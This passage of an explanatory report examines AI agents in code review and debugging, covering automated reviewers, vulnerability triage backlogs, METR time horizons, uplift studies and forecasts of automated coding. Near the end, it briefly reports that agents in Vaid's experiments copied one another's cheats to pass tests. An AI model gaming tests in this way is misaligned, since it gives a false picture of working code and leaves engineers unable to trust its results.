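Anthropic is reporting on itself here, and it sells tools based on this process. Reverts also miss mistakes that nobody noticed and those that engineers fixed with a further change. The team also tracks its incident rate, and treats a rise in either measure as a sign that it has only moved the human work elsewhere. At Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, AI agents wrote most new code by June 2026, and merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports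 that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. The company now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of keeping the total number of incidents constant.

The Claude Code team struggled to get its automated reviewers to finish. On one internal project, agents reviewed and revised a single change more than 50 times overnight. @IT reports that about 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of changes that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that took five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. This saves time, but the first review has to catch more.

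In the spring of 2026, before these improvements, a faulty change to Claude Code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use, according to Anthropic. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning from a conversation once after an idle period, but it did so on every turn (InfoQ, 2026). Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the team took more than a week to confirm the root cause. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when the team gave it the change and the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. By then the engineers knew which change to examine, so the test was easier than a real review.

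### When every reviewer is the same model

The reviewing agents in this process are all versions of Claude. paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that votes from one model are not independent. If three reviewers each miss one bug in five and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8% of bugs (0.2³). But if three quarters of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 15% of bugs, and adding a fourth copy of the model will hardly help.

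paddo, a developer who uses several companies' models, has some evidence of shared blind spots. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. In five weeks of logs, another company's model reviewed a change after Claude on 51 occasions, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One was a refund that the program counted twice when the payment service responded too slowly.

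The numbers are rough, as paddo admits. Twelve of the 29 reviews concerned a single large change, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them. The larger problem is that the logs include no comparison with a second review by Claude. Anthropic's reviewer kept finding old bugs on repeat reviews, so another pass by Claude might have caught some of these bugs too. Still, using a different model is an easy precaution.

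Companies have started to let AI reviewers approve changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised agents and a coordinator that can approve clean code or block a merge. Anthropic introduced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026, with an agent that approves changes a team's written policy allows. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". It also says that half of developers don't check AI-generated code because it takes too long. Automated review would add a check that those developers currently skip.

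### More reports than people can handle

Agents can find possible bugs much faster than people can sort real reports from false ones, a task known as triage. Project Glasswing provides the clearest figures. Since April 2026 Anthropic has used it to offer its strongest models to security researchers, and it publishes a ledger of some of the flaws found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) summarises an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them in the ledger:

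| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The 217 fixes amount to about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, excluding those it had since withdrawn or marked as duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that total findings grew by 11,813 in the eight weeks before that date, while fixes grew by only 15.

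The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company. Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202. Even if the true figure is twice the ledger's, most of the reported flaws are still unfixed.

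Part of the delay is at Anthropic, which said in October that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The experts in Maaz and colleagues' study needed an hour per bug. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about 13 years to review the remaining 23,000, and security flaws may take longer. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for every report. It also offers a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and triage them themselves.

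This moves the work to people who may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed assessment. Even with help from Anthropic's scanner and other tools, he still had to judge the reports.

### Which flaw to fix first

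The model's severity ratings are a poor guide for maintainers deciding which reports to handle first. Help Net Security compared ratings for 27 published flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Fourteen of the model's ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. Only one of the eight flaws it rated critical kept that rating. In Garrity's larger comparison in September, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

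One of the overrated flaws was in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs. The model described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The faulty lines don't show who normally holds such a credential. Garrity thinks better instructions from a specialist could improve the ratings, which seems plausible, since a maintainer could describe the usual installation in a few sentences.

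Companies that repair their own software do much better than volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, and Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. By contrast, in the first months of Glasswing, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that open-source maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The flaws in Firefox were probably no easier to repair than those in the average open-source library, but Mozilla could assign several teams to repairs.

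Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes the same imbalance from the perspective of someone who finds bugs. He filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and checked most of them himself. He could do this because a bug report is easy to verify, as it contains a short piece of code, the expected result and the actual one. A fix is harder to judge because it can run to hundreds of lines and there are usually many possible fixes.

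Keles also worries about fixes that cover only the reported case. In the shop, a maintainer might add a special case after a report about 30 items, then another after a report about 40, and every further multiple of the page size produces a new report. A single correct formula would fix them all, but somebody has to notice the pattern. Agents that send reports and patches one at a time could keep maintainers busy for years with bugs that share a cause.

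Maintainers rarely disputed his reports, and they questioned only once whether the behaviour was a bug. Stenberg's experience was different, and in the Python study two researchers often disagreed. Security reports are harder to judge, because a real bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach it and gain something from it.

Keles concludes that maintainers shouldn't fix every bug. If a fault has been in a program for ten years and nobody has run into it, a new feature may be a better use of their time. This argument is weaker for security flaws, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never try. So far VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. Perhaps most are unimportant, or the fixes arrived in time. For other bugs, Keles recommends testing while people are still writing the code. If an agent tries the page count with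 30 items before the shop opens, any bug it finds can be fixed without a report, triage or a maintainer.

Automatic patches would relieve the bottleneck only if maintainers could trust them. As long as many patches that pass every check are wrong, a maintainer who receives a report and a patch has to review both.

### Code that nobody has read

When a person writes a change and a colleague reads it, at least two people can explain it if it fails. On the Claude Code team, a low-risk change can reach users without anyone else approving it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. Few engineers on any large project ever did, but they usually knew whom to ask about a given part.

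Instead, the team asks Claude, which can explain any part of the code within minutes. This helps an engineer who needs to find something, but it is a weaker safeguard against mistakes. A model asked about `n // size + 1` might explain that the function divides the items into full pages and adds one page for the rest. That explanation sounds right and describes the code fairly well, but it repeats the mistake that caused the bug.

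The team's rule for responsibility is "You land it, you own it". According to @IT, whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it causes trouble. Reviews of serious incidents look at the whole system instead of blaming that person. The rule ensures that somebody responds to a failure, but it doesn't require that person to have understood the change beforehand. With fast rollback they may not need to, because restoring the old version stops most failures. But rollback can't undo every effect of a failure, such as the money lost when a program pays a thousand refunds twice.

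Code that moves money or deletes data therefore needs human review before release, even when the change is small. paddo notes that Anthropic always requires a person to review some code paths, including billing, and never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Anthropic's training material also tells customers to require approval from a designated code owner. That approval is useful only if the owner has time to read the changes, and for an owner who approves 200 a day, it is mostly a formality.

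With Claude Ship, much of the decision moves to whoever writes the approval policy. Help Net Security describes how a product manager at Anthropic asked whether anyone was correcting a misleading documentation page. An agent opened a pull request with the correction, the automated review found nothing to block it, and a documentation reviewer signed off. The change met the approval policy and went live that evening. This is sensible for a documentation page. But if a shop's policy also treated changes to page counts as routine, an agent could replace the old formula with one that returns 0 for an empty shop, and the policy's author would have approved the blank page in advance without seeing it.

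Whoever writes a policy can at least learn from failures by checking which kinds of change people later had to undo and requiring a person to approve those. Claude Code's engineers already turn past incidents into tests for their AI reviewer. As of October, though, they had no circuit breaker to tighten approvals automatically when reverts or incidents rise, and they wanted one before letting more changes merge without a person's approval.

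## Measuring how far current systems are from human engineers

The more often an agent's changes are correct, the more of them a team can safely merge unread, but agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a person needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a software engineer two hours.

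### From timed engineers to a curve

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its later public data cover 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets from these tasks to a horizon:

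1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all.
2. METR combines the times of the successful attempts into a geometric mean. For two attempts, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, and an expert's figure takes their place.
3. Each AI attempts the tasks several times, with the same instructions and the same scoring program.
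4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success and t the human time in minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 at a 50% chance and 4 at an 80% chance. The number α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals 0, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

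In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. The two figures are about two and a half doublings apart, so β is about 0.57, and each doubling in length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. The same curve also gives the horizon for stricter requirements:

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5, in human time |
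|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations from the first two. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that 50% is a low bar for work people rely on. How low that bar is depends on how hard the work is to check. An engineer who can test a new page-count formula in seconds by trying 30 items loses little if half the proposals are wrong. A team that merges changes without reading them needs reliability closer to the bottom row.

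The 50% and 80% horizons don't always move together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, twice GPT-5's, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%, so reliability on longer tasks improved later.

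### How firm the figures are

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Their model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

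This makes GPT-5's 25-minute horizon less informative than it looks. Both it and the extrapolated 9 minutes fall in the flat stretch, where a slight change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each AI's ability directly from its results on every task, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons. The chart may therefore measure general ability at this kind of task better than it measures how long a task, in human hours, an AI can complete.

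Human completion times are a second source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than average, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress is therefore better established than the claim that a model can do, say, 16 hours of an engineer's work.

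METR's estimates for the strongest models are imprecise even on its own terms. It put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to time people doing them. When METR enlarged its set in January, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, and it had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

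### METR's November 2026 update

In METR's assessment of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially. The original 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America gives four months for the chart before the update.

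Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result bears on software testing because designing an evaluation, like designing a test, requires deciding what to check and how to recognise a good answer. The resemblance is loose, since research evaluations have to measure something new and a test of a page count doesn't.

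This kind of work is also harder to measure. A program can score a function quickly, but METR's staff had to read the evaluation designs, and experts may disagree about them. Progress on checkable tasks fits Karpathy's argument about verifiability. The main open question about the chart is how far that progress carries over to other work.

Estimates for the newest models rely on extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The longest tasks in the data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours. They warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or steeply beyond that point.

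### Chains of steps

If an agent finds 90% of bugs, diagnoses 90% of those it finds, and fixes 90% of those it diagnoses, it completes the whole job for about 73% of bugs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To complete 90%, it would need to succeed about 96.5% of the time at each step.

The 73% is calculated on the assumption that the steps fail independently. If the agent failed on the same tenth of the bugs at every step, it would complete 90% of the jobs, and if it failed on a different tenth at each step, it would complete 70%. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, because an obscure bug is likely to be hard both to find and to fix.

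In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by the same AI on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure expected from METR's curve, if runs were independent, is about 60%. An AI thus tends to fail repeatedly on particular tasks instead of failing at random. This makes retrying less useful, just as shared blind spots make voting among copies of one model less useful.

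Models may also fail differently on long tasks than on short ones. If GPT-5's risk of failure had been the same for every minute a task would take a human, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a success rate of about 9% on eight-hour tasks. METR's curve gave 25 minutes and about 27%. GPT-5 therefore failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant risk would predict. One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

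*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that horizon curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, and that repeated runs of the same task are needed. Its own estimates also depend on assumptions that the data don't verify. Knowing when failures tend to occur would help people supervise agents. If most failures come from misreading the bug report, a person should check the agent's plan at the start, whereas regular checks make more sense if agents go off track after hours of work.

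### Benchmarks and jobs

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, none involves coordinating with other agents, few require economy with a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Repairing a shop's payment system differs from METR's tasks on most of these points. It may need agreement from another team, and a wrong attempt can charge customers twice. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since the benchmark tracks a real improvement at a kind of task that engineers do, but the 2025 paper did find that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks.

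Epoch AI took the opposite approach and tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and that they judge the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% on average. Their work met about two thirds of the criteria, so a person still had to finish it.

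In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which led Epoch's index of results from many benchmarks. This is evidence that benchmark scores overstate readiness for a job. But the test had only eleven tasks, and the ones that Epoch describes involve research, writing and design, so it doesn't measure how well the models would debug Epoch's software.

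### Naam's argument

The AI companies have larger samples of real work. OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks of different lengths inside the company, and Google has released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses both to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

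Naam then uses a rule of thumb connecting Epoch's index with the time horizon to estimate the figures one would expect from METR's chart. He gets roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their respective figures. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

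Much of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist working on familiar code can be far quicker. Naam reports that people expected this to account for a factor of up to ten. If it accounts for the full factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains, which is about two doublings. At one doubling every four months, the real-world horizon would trail the benchmark by about seven or eight months. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close large gaps, so his case depends on real-world growth being slow.

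OpenAI's own report gives a different impression. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the company's figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
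| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they come from extending a line through two points down to tasks far shorter than either. Still, they suggest that Naam and the people he criticises could both be right about the same agents, which became much better at sometimes completing a long job but not much better at reliably completing a short one.

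Some of the failures on short jobs may have little to do with ability. A researcher's ten-minute request can be ambiguous, and even a stronger model can't know whether an empty shop should have one page or none. Researchers probably also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on agents rose 62% between September and October, so habits were changing quickly. Neither point supports a forecast that agents will soon do months of work unsupervised, but both make four months of slow growth at the 80% level weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

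For debugging, the differences between kinds of work matter more than the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which involves noticing that something has gone wrong, 35% at launching such runs, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports a 43% success rate for building research infrastructure, and says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a while to correct.

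### Whether the tools make engineers faster

An agent that fails half the time may either save an engineer hours or waste them. Studies of uplift try to measure how much AI help speeds up a person's work. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on issues in their own projects, including bug fixes, with AI tools randomly allowed or disallowed for each issue. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected to be faster and afterwards still believed they had been.

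The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The mistaken belief still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

METR's update of February 2026 found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but the trial had a selection problem. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. If a developer has eight bugs that take an hour each with or without AI, and two that take five hours each by hand but half an hour each with AI, the true speed-up is 18 hours divided by 9, or 2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no speed-up. METR's range is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions analysing transcripts of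 agents' work, which doesn't require anyone to give up the tools but does require an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand.

Anthropic staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, and that staff who used its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), in Spanish).

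METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

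A factor of 12 for individuals and 2 for the company could both be true. If, for example, half of a company's progress depends on work that staff now do 12 times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. People may also count the time saved on work that they would never have done by hand. An engineer who has an agent write 200 extra tests in an afternoon might estimate that this saved a month.

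OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that prefers six people with agents to ten without them implicitly values each person with agents at least 1.67 times as much as one without. The choice was hypothetical, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the staff polls.

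These figures conflict less than they seem to because they cover different years, tools and quantities. The trials measured how long developers spent on particular issues with 2025 tools, while the Anthropic estimate covers a whole company's research in October 2026. The self-reports are the outliers, and this kind of evidence proved wrong when METR could compare it with measured times.

### What an improvement costs

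METR has also proposed a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an AI gets better results than a person for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from a highly tuned record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

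Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest is closer to tuning than to debugging, but as with a hard bug, the human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Unlike a time horizon, a cost measure counts those failed attempts.

### How debugging fits these measures

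Most of METR's software tasks involve building something new, so the time horizon mainly measures coding in general. It is also a poor fit for debugging because the length of a debugging task is hard to define. Suppose four engineers work on the same bug. Two fix it, in one hour and four hours, and the other two give up after a full day. METR's method would class the bug as a two-hour task, counting only the two successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Failed attempts are probably more common on obscure bugs than on small programming jobs.

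METR's trials of developers come closer, because the issues came from real projects and included bug fixes. But a single average over bug fixes and new features can't show whether AI helped with diagnosis or only with typing the patch. SWE-bench and the diagnosis benchmarks in earlier sections isolate those steps better, though they usually start from a known failure. OpenAI's monitoring figure covers the earlier step of noticing that something is wrong, in one company's training runs.

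A time horizon for debugging would have to start from what a customer reports, such as an empty fourth page, and count the engineers who never find the cause. Even then, the time an engineer takes could depend heavily on luck. The Claude Code team needed more than a week to confirm the root cause of the bug that cleared a conversation's old reasoning on every turn. An engineer who happened to open the right change on the first morning might have needed an hour.

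## When researchers expect machines to take over

Hardly anyone forecasts when machines will take over debugging alone. Kleppmann comes close, expecting machines to write proofs unaided within a few years, but proofs are only one way of checking a program. Most forecasters try to date the automation of all coding or of all AI research, both of which include testing and debugging. A machine that can do an engineer's whole job can also debug, so these dates are roughly the latest at which machines would take over debugging, at least in the companies the forecasts cover. Debugging might be automated years earlier, or it might be the part that delays full automation.

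The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group uses two milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, comes later, when a company would prefer automated researchers on their own to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

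Both definitions describe a hypothetical choice, so the forecast dates are not predictions of when companies will lay off engineers. A company with an Automated Coder could keep all its engineers, because people and AI together might still do more than AI alone. The definitions also don't require bug-free code, since the engineers the company would give up write bugs too.

### A forecast from three numbers

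In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a forecast that anyone can check with a calculator. It uses the coding uplift of software engineers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, supplied three estimates:

- Uplift is now 2, so engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it.
- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months.
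- An Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20.

The model uses the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. This excess is now 1 and has to reach 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, and counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Uplift would be 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November.

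Other values for the doubling time and the threshold give other dates:

| Excess doubles every | Uplift needed: 10 | Uplift needed: 20 | Uplift needed: 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

The threshold affects the forecast date less than the doubling time does. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than one doubling, or about three and a half months at Kokotajlo's rate, whereas each month added to the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings. The starting point also matters. The model gives May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial of developers, and September 2027 if it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April.

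Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise between such figures. He treated METR's 1.04 as a lower bound because of the trial's selection problem. He also considered a private estimate of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all AI research work, not just coding.

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. But the surveys ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had appeared when the trend predicted, and got 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened that to 5 months, partly because Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland believed that progress was slower.

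Staff probably exaggerate, but exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If they had always reported triple the true excess, the true excess would have grown from 0.08 to 1, still a twelvefold rise. The estimate is wrong only if the exaggeration has grown, which could happen if people increasingly count extra work they would never have done by hand.

The threshold of 20 is the hardest number to test. An engineer with an uplift of 5 still does things that agents can't, and a company that dismissed its engineers would lose that work. It would prefer AI alone only once AI could handle every kind of coding task. The authors' full model simulates tasks of varying difficulty, and in the median case it reaches this point at an uplift of 32. They chose the lower figure of 20 because the full model leaves out the fact that a company can also use AI for tasks it does less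 efficiently than people.

High uplift would not necessarily mean full replacement, however. If agents did 95% of the work in no time and engineers did the rest at their old speed, uplift would be 20, but the company would still need its engineers for the last 5%. In the shop, that 5% might include asking the owner what an empty list should show. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some coding tasks forever, and the full model assumes that AI eventually learns them all. Even so, the last few tasks could take much longer than the trend suggests.

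### Three forecasters with the same model

The group also estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive in two other ways. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a length the group considers sufficient. The second uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The group extends that curve to the revenue it would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

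All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. Their agreement is some evidence for those dates, but he chose the inputs to all three. The authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing his own numbers.

Some of the inputs to these forecasts are little more than impressions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings his forecast date forward by more than six months.

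Each author then adjusted the result by hand. In August their forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are close together but the late ones are 40 years apart, so most of the disagreement is about what happens if progress is slower than expected. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output but moved it a month earlier. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model and a shortage of good training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

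Halstead is also cautious because he thinks agents' alignment, meaning how well they do what people intend, could improve more slowly than their technical skill and limit uplift. In Vaid's experiments, for example, agents copied one another's cheats. An engineer who has to check whether an agent cheated to pass a test saves less time, however well the agent writes code.

### The revision of November 2026

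Less than three months later the group brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given even odds of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. An Automated Coder should come before a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the new forecast implies that machines could take over the leading company's debugging in 2027 or sooner.

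The main reason was METR's estimate, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the report's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase the computing power it uses to train models more quickly.

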